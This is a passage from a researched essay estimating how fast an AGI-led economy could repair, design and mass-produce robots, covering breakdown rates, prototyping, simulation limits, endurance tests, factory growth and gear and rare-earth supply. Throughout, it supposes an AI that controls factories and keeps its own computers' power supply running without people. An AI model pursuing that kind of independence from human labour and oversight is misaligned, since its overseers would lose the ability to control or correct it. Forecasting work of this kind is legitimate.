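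A fleet cannot maintain itself once *h*, the hours of robot labour per repair, reaches *M*, the hours between a robot's breakdowns, because repairs would then take up all the robots' time. With weekly breakdowns, the limit is 168 hours of robot labour per repair. If robots work at a third of human speed, that equals 56 hours of human work. Changing an elbow motor should take far less. But without people, *h* would also have to include the labour needed to make the new motor, from mining the copper to winding the coils. Robots would also have to run the power stations and chip plants, so the fleet could fall short well before *h* reached *M*.

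Lee concedes that an AI that needed only a thousand robot bodies could cope with weekly breakdowns by repairing or replacing the robots. The formula doesn't include fleet size, so the share of robots out of action would be the same in a fleet of a billion. But the larger fleet would be harder to supply with parts. Existing factories could probably make enough motors for a thousand robots, while a billion robots that broke down every week would need tens of billions of repairs a year.

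Averages can also hide a shared defect. If a factory made 100,000 robots in one month and they all had an elbow bearing that wore out after about 1,000 hours, most would fail at nearly the same time, including those that were supposed to repair the others. An AI could reduce this risk by mixing designs and putting robots into service gradually, or by running a few robots harder than the rest so that any shared defect showed up in them first.

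### Modules and old machinery

Binder's idea of swapping failed modules and repairing them elsewhere could also apply to the robots, with a whole forearm or leg as the module. Digit 5's hands detach quickly and have a mounting that follows an international standard, so they can be exchanged for other makers' tools. Hurst expects builders to combine the motor and cycloidal reducer of a large joint into a single module.

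The owner needs enough spare modules to cover the time that broken ones spend in repair. A thousand working robots need 1,000 times the repair time divided by *M*, the average time between failures. If every breakdown were in the same module and each repair took a week, weekly breakdowns would require a thousand spares, one per robot. With 2,000 hours between failures, 84 would be enough. But each module adds a joint in the frame and an electrical connector that can fail. Figure simplified its forearm by removing parts, which may improve reliability more than making parts easy to replace.

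Robots designed for repair should be among the easier machines for other robots to fix, because they can come to a clean, well-lit workshop and every unit of a model has its bolts in the same places. A forty-year-old pump in a cellar would be harder to fix. Someone may have modified it without updating the drawings, and pipes installed later may block the bolts. Newman lists tightening a bolt in a tight space and dealing with a stuck one among the skills a general-purpose robot would need.

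Such work, like removing a rusted bolt, is hard for both the robot's controller and its body. The robot has to push hard in an awkward place, which is what worries Binder, and also sense whether the bolt is turning or about to snap. If the bolt snaps, the robot has to find another way to remove it, probably with a drill. There may be no room for a second robot to help, and the heat, water or dust that damaged the pump can also damage the robot's joints. A failed repair could stop the whole plant.

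There is also less reason to automate repairs early. Training a robot to load parts can be worth the effort because the robot repeats the task all day, whereas a particular pump might fail once in ten years. BMW's choices fit this pattern. According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, robots of this kind are for now doing repetitive or physically demanding tasks, and Figure's robots will next sort parts for the assembly line.

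An AGI would not need separate training for each pump, so it could probably take on repairs sooner than present methods allow. Scrapping old equipment, as Binder suggests, would be easiest where the plant could shut down temporarily. A power station that supplied the AI's own computers would be harder to shut down, and people would have to maintain it until robots could.

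## How far could AI shorten the design and testing of new robots?

Robots would need better joints, skins and hands than today's to survive for years in a steelworks or find a hidden connector by feel. An AGI could probably design a promising part within hours, but someone would still have to make it, try it and find out how long it lasts.

### The prototyping cycle

Engineers develop hardware in repeated cycles. To make a new wrist joint, they first design it by choosing a motor and gears, calculating the loads and drawing every part. They then order the parts, and suppliers cut the gears and wind the coils. After assembling the joint, the engineers test whether it moves as intended and how soon it breaks. They redesign whatever went wrong and start again.

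The London company Humanoid (2025) says it took a two-legged robot from initial design to working prototype in five months, compared with an industry average of 18 to 24 months. Its engineers compared six leg designs in simulation and chose the motors before making any hardware. The robot walked stably 48 hours after final assembly. The company's wheeled robot took seven months, according to *Humanoid takes seven-month path to HMND 01 Alpha* (Oitzman, 2026). Both robots were early prototypes, so these figures don't include the time needed to develop a durable robot.

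Suppliers account for much of the difference in how quickly companies develop robots. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) estimates that a Western humanoid company may need more than three months to get a custom motor and gearbox. The company spends weeks agreeing on the specification and six to eight weeks waiting for samples, then checks them and orders again. Unitree, which makes its own motors and gearboxes, can turn a new design into a sample actuator within weeks. Chinese companies that buy parts from suppliers can get samples the same day or the next.

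SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* argues that being close to factories helped the Chinese company DJI beat GoPro in the drone market. Each new version of GoPro's drone took several weeks because the factories were an ocean away from the designers, while DJI could get parts from factories in Shenzhen within hours. The Information reports that American robotics start-ups are now in such a hurry that a venture capitalist flew home from Shenzhen with a suitcase of components for them. A German industry representative told Shenzhen Government Online that work that might take six months to a year elsewhere takes one or two weeks in Shenzhen. The city has an interest in publishing that claim, and the speedup looks too large to be typical.

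Much of this time is spent waiting for another company to reply, fit the work into its schedule or make a delivery. An AI that controlled the workshops could remove a good part of that wait without inventing anything. But repeated design cycles can still take years, even when each one is fast. When Unitree's G1 humanoid came out in 2024, it could carry two or three kilograms with bent arms for only two or three minutes before it overheated. By June 2026, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, it could carry five kilograms for 10 to 15 minutes. Unitree is one of the fastest developers in the industry, and that improvement took it about two years.

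The table shows an example cycle with invented figures. Design takes 4 weeks, making and assembling the parts takes 6, and testing takes 8. Redesign counts as the design step of the next cycle.

| Case | Design | Parts and assembly | Tests | One cycle | Five cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 18 weeks | 90 weeks |
| Instant design | 0 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 70 |
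| Instant design, parts within a week | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 45 |
| The same, with tests half as long | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 25 |

Instant design would shorten the project by only 22 percent. An AI might save more time by reducing the number of cycles. If it predicted enough faults to finish in three 14-week cycles instead of five, the project would take 42 weeks, less than half of the original 90.

Testing prototypes in parallel also reduces the number of design cycles. A company that builds 20 versions of a robot's wrist, with different gears, seals and greases, can learn in one round what would otherwise take several. This works less well when one fault hides another. If a finger cable snaps after 300 hours and ends the test, nobody learns that the bearing behind it would have failed after 900 hours.

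### How much testing could simulation replace?

If simulations could answer every question about a new part, a fast enough AI could do most hardware research in a computer. According to an article in Inference Magazine, the crux is whether they can. Its example is a robot shoulder that uses magnets instead of gears. To design one entirely in simulation, an AI would have to find the best arrangement and strength of the magnets while also weighing durability, weight and ease of manufacture. The article predicts that very good AI will minimise the number of build-and-test cycles but not eliminate them.

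Simulators are good at predicting how rigid parts move, because the motion follows from masses, lengths and forces that engineers know. They are also good at predicting stress in solid metal. To find where a bracket would bend or crack, the software divides it into thousands of small pieces and calculates how hard each one pulls on its neighbours. Robots now learn to walk mostly in simulation. Sangbae Kim, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that such training had solved much of the problem, but only after engineers had built motors that survived the robot's mistakes.

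Contact is much harder to simulate. When a fingertip presses on a bottle cap, the force can rise from zero to its full value within a fraction of a millimetre, and the grip depends on moisture and the texture of both surfaces. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, explains that most simulators treat bodies and joints as perfectly rigid. A controller trained in one may learn to exploit the simulator's errors and then do worse on a real robot. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) adds that simulators only partly capture friction, soft materials and backlash, the looseness between gear teeth. Many also simplify contact to run faster, so a simulated movement can look right while the forces are wrong.

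Researchers have still transferred some contact skills to real robots. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes a robot hand that learned to grasp and manipulate objects in simulation and then did so in reality without further training. In *SimWeaver* (2026), robots learned to handle cloth in the same way. Grippers without touch sensors squeeze cloth almost as hard as they can, which leaves hardly any room for several layers. In simulation, this makes the layers pass through one another. The researchers avoided the problem by switching off collisions between layers of cloth right next to the gripper.

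That shortcut makes the simulation less realistic where the gripper touches the cloth. This does little harm to the controller, because a robot can see the cloth and correct its movements. But an engineer predicting when the gripper's rubber pads will wear through can't rely on such corrections.

Wear is difficult to predict because simulation has to be combined with experiments. In a common formula, the volume of material worn away equals *K* × load × sliding distance ÷ hardness. A simulator can calculate the load and distance for each gear tooth, but *K* has to be measured. It depends on the materials and the grease, and can differ by a factor of a thousand or more between a dry surface and a well-greased one. A little dust in the joint also changes it.

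AI could also improve the simulators, since they are software. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), four AI agents, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, designed robots and proposed changes to the simulator. An automatic check decided which changes to accept. Each physical test of a robot could therefore make later simulations more accurate and reduce the number of prototypes needed. People still built, tested and filmed the robots, and judged the results from the videos.

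In *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026), a language model designed flexible arms that bend like an elephant's trunk when cables pull on them. Several of the designs worked when the researchers built them. Most of the designs were fairly simple, partly because of the simulator's limits. The system could check whether a design was physically valid, but not how well it would do a job. So AI can already design simple robots. An AGI should do this much better, but it would need the same kinds of measurement to know how long a robot would last.

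### New skins, muscles and gears

Inference Magazine expects robots to need new kinds of parts for the tasks that present robots could not do even with better control, and it uses research funded by the British agency ARIA as a guide to what those parts might be. Jenny Read, who directs the ARIA programme, similarly argues in its founding document, *Robotic Dexterity* (2024), that AI will have a limited effect on dexterity without comparable advances in hardware. She set a goal of transforming robotic manipulation within five years.

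The programme's budget is now £94 million, according to ARIA's *Robot Dexterity*. ARIA lists 26 projects, of which one, on air-powered muscles, has closed. Some of the others would replace the motors and gears that make robot fingers weak or bulky, as techUK's *Robot Actuators* (2025) explains:

| Part | How it works | Possible advantage |
|---|---|---|
| HASEL artificial muscle | Electric charge squeezes a liquid inside a soft pouch, which changes shape and pulls | No gears, and almost no heat or energy use when holding still |
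| Surface-tension actuator | A voltage moves or reshapes liquid droplets between layers of material | Enough torque from a device that fits inside a finger joint |
| Magnetic transmission | Magnets pass on force without touching one another | No gear teeth to wear out |
| Stretchable-fibre muscle | Thin fibres change length with voltage, and thousands work as a bundle | Light muscles that a factory could spin like thread |

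Early results are promising. In ARIA's *Smarter Robot Bodies, one year on*, Nick Kellaris of Artimus Robotics reports that the company's HASEL muscles produce ten times as much force for their weight as when the project began. The team has also built a first robot hand with them. In another project, the company Vsim has a simulator that cuts the time to train a robot on a task from hours to minutes.

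AI could greatly speed up some steps of the HASEL project but not others. Kellaris's partners at the University of Bristol simulate each finger before anyone builds it. ARIA's *New material systems for HASEL actuators* (2025) reports that their main delay was converting engineering drawings into a form the simulator could use. An AGI could do this almost at once. Kellaris also wants new materials, since most HASEL muscles have used plastics developed for capacitors. An AI could suggest candidates, but somebody would have to make and measure them. Some manufacturing steps are also slow.

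Electronic skin is closer to use. ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026) describes TACTO, a fingertip skin from the company Touchlab that senses when an object is about to slip. In one experiment it helped a robot hold a melting piece of ice. In June 2026 the skin, fitted to a Shadow Dexterous Hand, kept working through repeated demonstrations at a robotics conference. Touchlab's founder, Zaki Hussein, says sensors that do well in the laboratory can still wear out too quickly, give inconsistent readings or be hard to integrate. A busy conference is a harder test than a laboratory, but it lasts only days, and the question in Inference Magazine was about a month of intense use.

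### Endurance tests

If a new robot joint has to last 10,000 hours, running one at normal load for that long takes about 14 months, however good the designer is.

Testing many joints at once helps only with some kinds of failure. If breakdowns happen at random, so that an old robot is no more likely to fail than a new one, 100 robots running for 100 hours provide as much evidence as one running for 10,000. The chance of seeing no failures in *T* robot-hours is e^(−*T*/*M*), where *M* is the average time between failures. Beijing's target for *M* is 2,000 hours, and a fleet that only just met it would have a 10 percent chance of running for 4,600 robot-hours without a failure. If 100 robots ran for two days, or 4,800 robot-hours, without a breakdown, that would therefore be good evidence that they met the target.

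Wear builds up with use, so a hundred people who each wear new shoes for a day won't learn whether the soles will last a year. To find out sooner, engineers use accelerated life testing, in which they make a part wear faster than normal and calculate how much ordinary use the test represents. The table applies three common methods to the 10,000-hour target. The load figure uses the ball-bearing formula, in which life falls with the cube of the load, and the heat figure uses a rule of thumb that life halves for every 10-degree rise in temperature.

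| Method | Example | Length of the test | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the pauses | A joint that normally moves a quarter of the time moves nonstop | 2,500 hours (15 weeks) | The joint needs the pauses to cool |
| Add load | A ball bearing carries twice its normal load | 1,250 hours (7 weeks) | The load dents the metal |
| Add heat | A rubber seal runs 30 degrees hotter | 1,250 hours (7 weeks) | The rubber breaks down in a way it never would in normal use |

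All three methods assume that the part fails for the same reason in the test as in ordinary use, and that the formula is right. If a part's life fell with the square of the load instead of the cube, doubling the load would make it wear only four times as fast, and the 1,250-hour test would represent 5,000 hours of use. Engineers can check the formula for ball bearings against decades of data. Accelerated testing is least reliable for the inventions that Inference Magazine says robots need, because nobody has comparable data on them. Before relying on it for a new artificial muscle, researchers would have to test the muscle at several loads, some of them close to normal.

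Engineers can also estimate how long a part will last by measuring its wear. If a gear tooth has lost a tenth of the thickness it is allowed to lose after 1,000 hours, it may last about 10,000. This works for steady wear but not for fatigue cracks, which can stay hidden until shortly before the part breaks.

An AI could put the robots to work before it finished the 14 months of testing needed to show that the design lasts. At Binder's prices, a robot can pay for itself in about 1,000 hours, so the AI could start using new robots after a six-week test, while keeping a few test units that had run for many more hours than the rest of the fleet. If the test units failed at 4,000 hours, the AI would have some time to make replacement parts before most of the fleet reached that point. Waiting for the full test would make more sense for a robot that had to repair the AI's own power supply.

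### Whether better bodies have to come first

The design delay might be short if an AGI could use existing robots, as the teleoperation argument suggests. Read's objection is that a human operator's success is weaker evidence than it seems, because the human brain is very good at working around poor hardware. A program that did the same might need a lot of expensive computing, when a better hand would make the task easy. But this objection is mainly about cost, since an AGI would by definition be about as adaptable as the operator.

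Engineers can also design around a part that is hard to make. Strain wave gears took the Japanese company Harmonic Drive decades to perfect, and many in the industry think a Chinese rival, Leaderdrive, is still less reliable after more than 20 years. Unitree avoided the problem by choosing simpler gears and larger motors, then worked on the overheating that followed. In an interview with Schneider in *The Robots Are Here*, Niko Ciminelli, who helped write the Unitree study, argues that a robot doing electrical work in a data centre would not need human-like hands, because a purpose-built tool and a specially trained model could do the cabling. He expected the first such robots in 2026. He also calls it naive to think that America could "AI our way out" of its shortage of parts suppliers, though this objection is about producing robots rather than inventing them.

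Tesla's experience is evidence that new hands take time. It first showed a humanoid in 2022. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Tesla engineer named the hand as one of the hardest parts to finalize and said there were still concerns about the reliability of its custom gears. Elon Musk wants to be sure the robot does not wear out after a month of use. Testing that takes only about a month, so Tesla must have spent most of the four years on repeated redesign, software and production problems. An AGI could shorten at least the redesign and software work.

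Binder also replies that designs can improve during the factory build-out, which he expects to take several years anyway. He thinks AGI operators could report exactly what went wrong with each robot and design a better one. On the illustrative figures, five cycles with instant design would take 70 weeks, which fits within that period. Unitree already improves its designs during production to some extent. In October 2025 it added active cooling around the G1's pelvis, and later batches overheated less easily.

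However, changing a design during production disrupts manufacturing. Musk expects Tesla's new line to need at least a year to reach full speed because parts of the robot are still changing. Each change can require new moulds, tools and orders to suppliers. An AI could limit the disruption by finalising the design of the arms and legs early and making the hand a separate module, so that the factory could switch to a better hand without rebuilding the rest of the line.

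## How quickly could robots be produced in large numbers?

Once someone has a robot worth copying, most of the remaining delay is build-out delay, which depends on how many robots factories make now and how quickly they could make more. In a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate the 2025 output of five types of robot and how fast the output of each had grown since 2022.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
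|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the trend in humanoid production continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't rely on this, because it is much easier to go from hundreds of robots to thousands than from 500,000 to a million. Also, over 60 percent of humanoids in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data rather than productive work, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Production of robot arms has grown slowly because they are an established product with a steady market, though growth picked up in the 2010s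 when Chinese manufacturing expanded.

The number of humanoids shipped in that half-year is uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three counts: one of 19,100, one from Counterpoint of more than 22,000, and one from a Chinese industry alliance of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites another Chinese industry report that claimed more than 40,000. The highest count is about twice the lowest, a difference equal to less than a year of growth at the current pace.

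According to Counterpoint figures reported in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), more than 38,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in the first nine months of the year, including over 16,000 in the third quarter. Shipments averaged about 11,000 a quarter in the first half, so they were doubling roughly every eight months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000.

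Robot makers' targets are a poor guide to their output. Agility Robotics designed its RoboFab plant in Oregon to scale to over 10,000 humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it makes between 150 and 500. UBTech raised its 2026 target for one series of humanoids to 5,000, but it delivered only about a thousand humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year. Tesla aimed for at least 5,000 in 2025 but shipped a few hundred at most, according to a count cited by Fortune (2026). Some of these companies may have been able to build more but lacked orders or a finished design. By contrast, the Chinese company AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in six months, and its total production had reached 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

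### Growth in past emergencies

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Demand would be almost unlimited, and money would hardly be a constraint. To estimate how much faster factories could expand, they looked at products that governments suddenly needed in large numbers. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after demand jumped, and the last column divides the second figure by the first.

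| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
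| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière multiply current annual growth by 1.4 to 2.2, the range for the most comparable cases, which exclude rubber and drones. Output of four-legged robots, for example, now grows about 2.3-fold a year. The multiplier would raise that to between 3.2-fold and about 5-fold, so output would double every five to seven months instead of every ten. They round this to five to eight months. For robot arms, drones and wheeled robots, they estimate a doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

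For humanoids, they assume that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when growth will have slowed to a doubling every nine months and factories will be making about 200,000 a year. So far this looks about right, since nine-month doublings from the third-quarter pace would give roughly 230,000. Three years of accelerated growth would then raise output to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

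The wartime comparison could be wrong in either direction. Robot production could grow more slowly, because governments at war can order whole industries to switch products, as car makers did to military vehicles, and no company could do that to its suppliers. It could also grow faster, because machines that could replace most manual labour would be worth far more than tanks, which would give investors stronger reasons to fix shortages. The rubber industry may be the closest parallel to humanoids, because it also began with almost nothing. It grew faster than any other case in the table, but took four years to build even with government money and wartime urgency.

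### Factories

Until new factories open, output can't rise much above its existing trend. Denain and Rivière think a Chinese company with unlimited money could build a robot factory in six to nine months, though ten to twelve is more usual. In the West, where a new plant takes two years or more, converting a car plant would be quicker. Ford converted a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

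The number of factories needed depends on how many robots each can make. Denain and Rivière assume that RoboFab, which has 70,000 square feet, could reach 60 percent of its target of 10,000 robots a year, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year. At RoboFab's density, making 10 million humanoids a year would require 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000.

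The figure for robots per square foot is based on a production target that RoboFab has never approached. At its present output, RoboFab makes at most about a twelfth as many. The higher figure has some support from its similarity to car plants and from a factory for four-legged robots with about the same density. Even if the true density were several times lower, money and a year or two of construction could solve the problems of floor space and labour.

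### Which parts would run out first

Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each component with the number that one robot needs. The world makes more than enough cameras, bearings, batteries and wires. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 percent of the cameras now made. For each of the scarcer parts, the table shows how many humanoids a year could be built if robot makers got the world's entire supply.

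| Part | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |

A humanoid needs all of its gearboxes, or reducers, so the scarcest type limits how many robots can be built. The world makes 3 million planetary reducers a year, which would be enough for 500,000 humanoids at six per robot. It also makes 2 million cycloidal reducers, which would be enough for the same number at four per robot, and 12 million strain wave reducers, which would be enough for a million.

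The real limit is lower because other customers need these parts too. If a typical robot arm has six joints, the 570,000 arms that factories make each year already use about 3.4 million reducers of various kinds. Complex hands would make the shortage worse. If most makers copied the hands of Tesla's Optimus, which together have about 50 actuators, each humanoid might need at least three times as many reducers, and suppliers may not have the equipment to make reducers small enough for hands. But Denain and Rivière expect the first big customers to be in warehouses, logistics and light manufacturing, where simpler hands will do.

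The current supply of reducers is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. With output doubling every eight months, humanoid makers would reach that limit in about two years, but reducer supply will probably grow. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with suppliers' existing plans. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Reducer production should be easier to expand than chip production, because reducers need accuracy to within micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require a clean room. Chinese suppliers are also investing heavily and accepting low profits, as Chinese makers of solar panels and car batteries did.

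McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* is less optimistic about strain wave reducers. To make more of them, a supplier needs special tools and measuring equipment, followed by a long period of testing before robot makers will trust the parts. McKinsey thinks cycloidal reducers are easier to scale up, although they are one of the two scarcest parts in Epoch's table. McKinsey considers the risk even greater for planetary roller screws, which use threaded rollers around a shaft to turn a motor's rotation into a strong straight push. Humanoid.guide (2026), an industry guide, expects the grinding of their threads to be the main limit on output until 2027 or 2028.

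Suppliers also have little reason to expand while orders are small, and robots stay expensive partly because suppliers don't expand. A surge in orders would solve that problem but wouldn't shorten the testing. An AI could speed up endurance tests only to the extent that accelerated methods are reliable for the part being tested. Epoch's figure of a 10- to 30-fold increase is a judgement about how quickly suppliers would respond, without a supporting calculation comparable to the one for present supply.

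### Epoch's range for the end of 2030

If the shock came at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of full-speed production before the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière therefore estimate lower humanoid production than the wartime cases suggest. All figures are annual production rates.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Very hard |
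|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | about 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

By comparison, the market research firm IDC (2026) forecasts that humanoid shipments will pass 510,000 a year by 2030. Epoch's lowest figure is about three times as high because Epoch assumes that robots will suddenly become much more capable.

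A humanoid robot that works 19.5 hours a day at half human speed does as much work in a week as 1.7 people working 40 hours each, so ten million would replace about 17 million people. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, many of whom do work that an AGI could do without a body.

Arms and specialised machines, rather than humanoids, would also do most of the manual factory work in Binder's inventory. If arm output doubled every 10 to 16 months after a shock, it would rise from 570,000 a year to between 3 and 7 million a year in three years. Those arms would compete with humanoids for reducers.

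Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers, engineers and workers run the expansion, and that no robots help build robots. Neither assumption would hold for long after AGI. An AGI could plan many factories at once, find alternative suppliers and diagnose faults on new production lines within minutes. Robot labour would make less difference at first, since building and staffing the assembly plants for even 10 million humanoids a year would take at most about 160,000 people. It would matter more later, once companies had trouble hiring enough people for the mines and parts factories as well. Epoch's range is therefore probably too low for an expansion led by AGI, but nobody has measured by how much.

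### Can Western companies get enough reducers?

*The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation paper by Alden and Amelia Michael, finds that China does not control most major robot components, which companies can usually buy from America, Japan, Europe or other allied countries. Japanese and European companies also have about 85 percent of the market for traditional industrial robots. Drawing on the paper, Alden writes in an analysis of rare earth supplies that precision reducers "do not bottleneck the Western robotics supply chain". Michael adds in *24 Fun Facts about Industrial Robotics* that Harmonic Drive Systems, the world's largest maker of strain wave reducers, is using only half its capacity.

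This is compatible with Epoch's ceiling. The Foundation for American Innovation found that companies outside China can buy the parts for industrial robots at present volumes, while Denain and Rivière estimated how many humanoids the world could build if it put every available reducer into them. Harmonic Drive's idle capacity would raise the limit for strain wave reducers, but planetary and cycloidal reducers would still run out at 500,000 robots. A Western company could easily get gears for a few thousand humanoids next year, but it would have to wait for its suppliers to expand if it wanted to build several million.

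Designers can partly avoid a shortage of gears by using larger motors, as many Chinese companies do. Larger motors need more magnets.

### Magnets and export controls

Strong, compact motors use magnets made mainly of neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium and the similar metal praseodymium are light rare earths. Manufacturers add small amounts of dysprosium or terbium to keep the magnets from weakening when hot. Both are heavy rare earths and are much scarcer than the light ones.

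Alden finds consistent published estimates of 2 to 4.5 kilograms of magnets per humanoid. Robots with high gear ratios use less, while those with light gearing and large motors use more. A kilogram of the two likely magnet grades would normally contain 28 or 42 grams of dysprosium. Manufacturers can halve that by concentrating the dysprosium near the boundaries between the magnet's tiny crystals, which brings the average for the two grades to 17.5 grams. A robot with 3.25 kilograms of magnets, the middle of the range, would then contain about 57 grams of dysprosium.

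Making ten million such robots a year would take 570,000 kilograms of dysprosium, about 12 percent of the world's supply of heavy rare earths. World sales of dysprosium and terbium in 2024 were equivalent to about 4.7 million kilograms of dysprosium, counting each kilogram of terbium as 2.5 of dysprosium because it adds 2.5 times as much heat resistance. The robots would also use about a tenth of the world's light rare earths. Electric cars already use 31 percent of the heavy rare earths, as much as making 26 million humanoids a year would. The result depends on Alden's guess about magnet grades, and if it is off by one grade, the heavy rare earth figure could change by up to 50 percent.

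So the world has enough magnet material for Epoch's plausible range, provided that other users give some up. Companies outside China have less access to it, because hardly anyone refines heavy rare earths outside China's sphere of influence, and since April 2025 Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each shipment of dysprosium or terbium. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains that this licence requirement remains in force. The truce suspends only the broader controls that China announced in October 2025, which would apply even to some foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. In November 2026 China extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. According to McKinsey, Elon Musk has said publicly that magnet shortages affected production of Tesla's Optimus.

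Light rare earths are easier to get than heavy ones. China does not restrict exports of the refined light metals, and refineries elsewhere produce enough for 8.7 million robots a year if all their output went to robots. Mines outside China and Myanmar extract about twice as much as those refineries can process. The most promising source of heavy rare earths outside Asia is Serra Verde, a Brazilian mine, but the West still has little capacity to separate the metals after mining.

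Companies could also use fewer rare earth magnets by choosing higher gear ratios, or ferrite magnets for the larger joints. If car makers switched to motors without magnets, they would free magnets for robots.

Export controls may affect where robots are made more than how many are made. Chinese companies made over 97 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), and they have access to the magnets that robots need. An AI that controlled only American industry would face a longer delay than one that could buy from China or operate there.

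### A billion robots from car plants

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, reaches a far higher number than Epoch. Like Shulman, he starts from the car industry:

- The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, they weigh 135 billion kilograms.
- A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so the same weight of robots would be 1.7 billion.
- If half the capacity is lost in the conversion, about 840 million remain, which Todd rounds to a billion a year.

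One forecaster thinks car companies might take less than five years to switch to making robots, because they switched to planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War. He expects enough demand because costs usually fall by about 20 percent each time production doubles. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000.

Much of a car's weight is in large metal parts that presses and casting machines form quickly, whereas a robot's reducers weigh little but need slow, precise grinding. Todd doesn't account for this difference when assuming that a kilogram of robot is no harder to make than a kilogram of car. The table compares what a billion humanoids a year would require with what the world makes now. It uses the reducer counts and floor space from Epoch's study, Alden's magnet figures and the 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery of the Figure 03.

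| Requirement | For a billion humanoids a year | Available now | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducers, 22 per robot | 22 billion | 17 million | 1,300 times |
| Heavy rare earths | 57 million kg | 4.7 million kg | 12 times |
| Light rare earths | 920 million kg | 87 million kg | 11 times |
| Factory floor, if all car plants converted | 11 billion sq ft | 900 million sq ft | 12 times |
| Batteries | 2.3 billion kWh | 2 billion kWh | 1.2 times |

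Car plants could help supply batteries, and their suppliers already make similar motors and electronics. At Epoch's figure for annual output per unit of floor space, all the world's car plants combined would produce only about 80 million humanoids a year. Because a robot is much smaller than a car, a plant designed for this scale might produce several times as many in the same space, but it would still need enough gears for them.

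Todd recognises some of these problems. He asks readers who know about manufacturing to check the conversion, and says that another component, such as a sensor, might run out first. If companies couldn't use car plants, he expects a much longer wait. Growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years at the yearly doubling Tesla managed with cars for much of its growth. A reader replied that factories are usually limited by materials and parts rather than floor space, that robots are more like surgical robots than cars, and that the expansion would take 20 years. AgiBot's 20,000 robots suggest that the reader is too pessimistic about assembly, but the point about parts agrees with Epoch's findings.

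Todd's and Epoch's estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Epoch's plausible range of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year applies three years after the shock, while Todd's estimate allows five years. If output kept growing at the accelerated rates from the wartime comparison, about 3.5 to 5.5 times a year, two more years would bring it to between 60 and 300 million a year. That is still well short of a billion, and it assumes the supply of gears and magnets grows as quickly.

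Todd also guesses that a superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects an even faster build-out. To reach a billion robots a year in five years with present designs, gear makers would have to double their output about every six months. American synthetic rubber production grew slightly faster than that during World War II, but gear makers would start with an established industry and have to keep up the pace for ten doublings. An AI might reduce the growth needed by designing robots with fewer or simpler gears, as Unitree has done, or by building more single-purpose machines and fewer humanoids.

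## How long would an automated economy take to outgrow the present one?

The supply of gears and magnets limits how quickly factories can make robots, but an automated economy would also have to build power stations, steelworks and machine tools. Building any of these requires some of the others. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast such an economy could grow as a whole, using government records of what each industry buys and owns.

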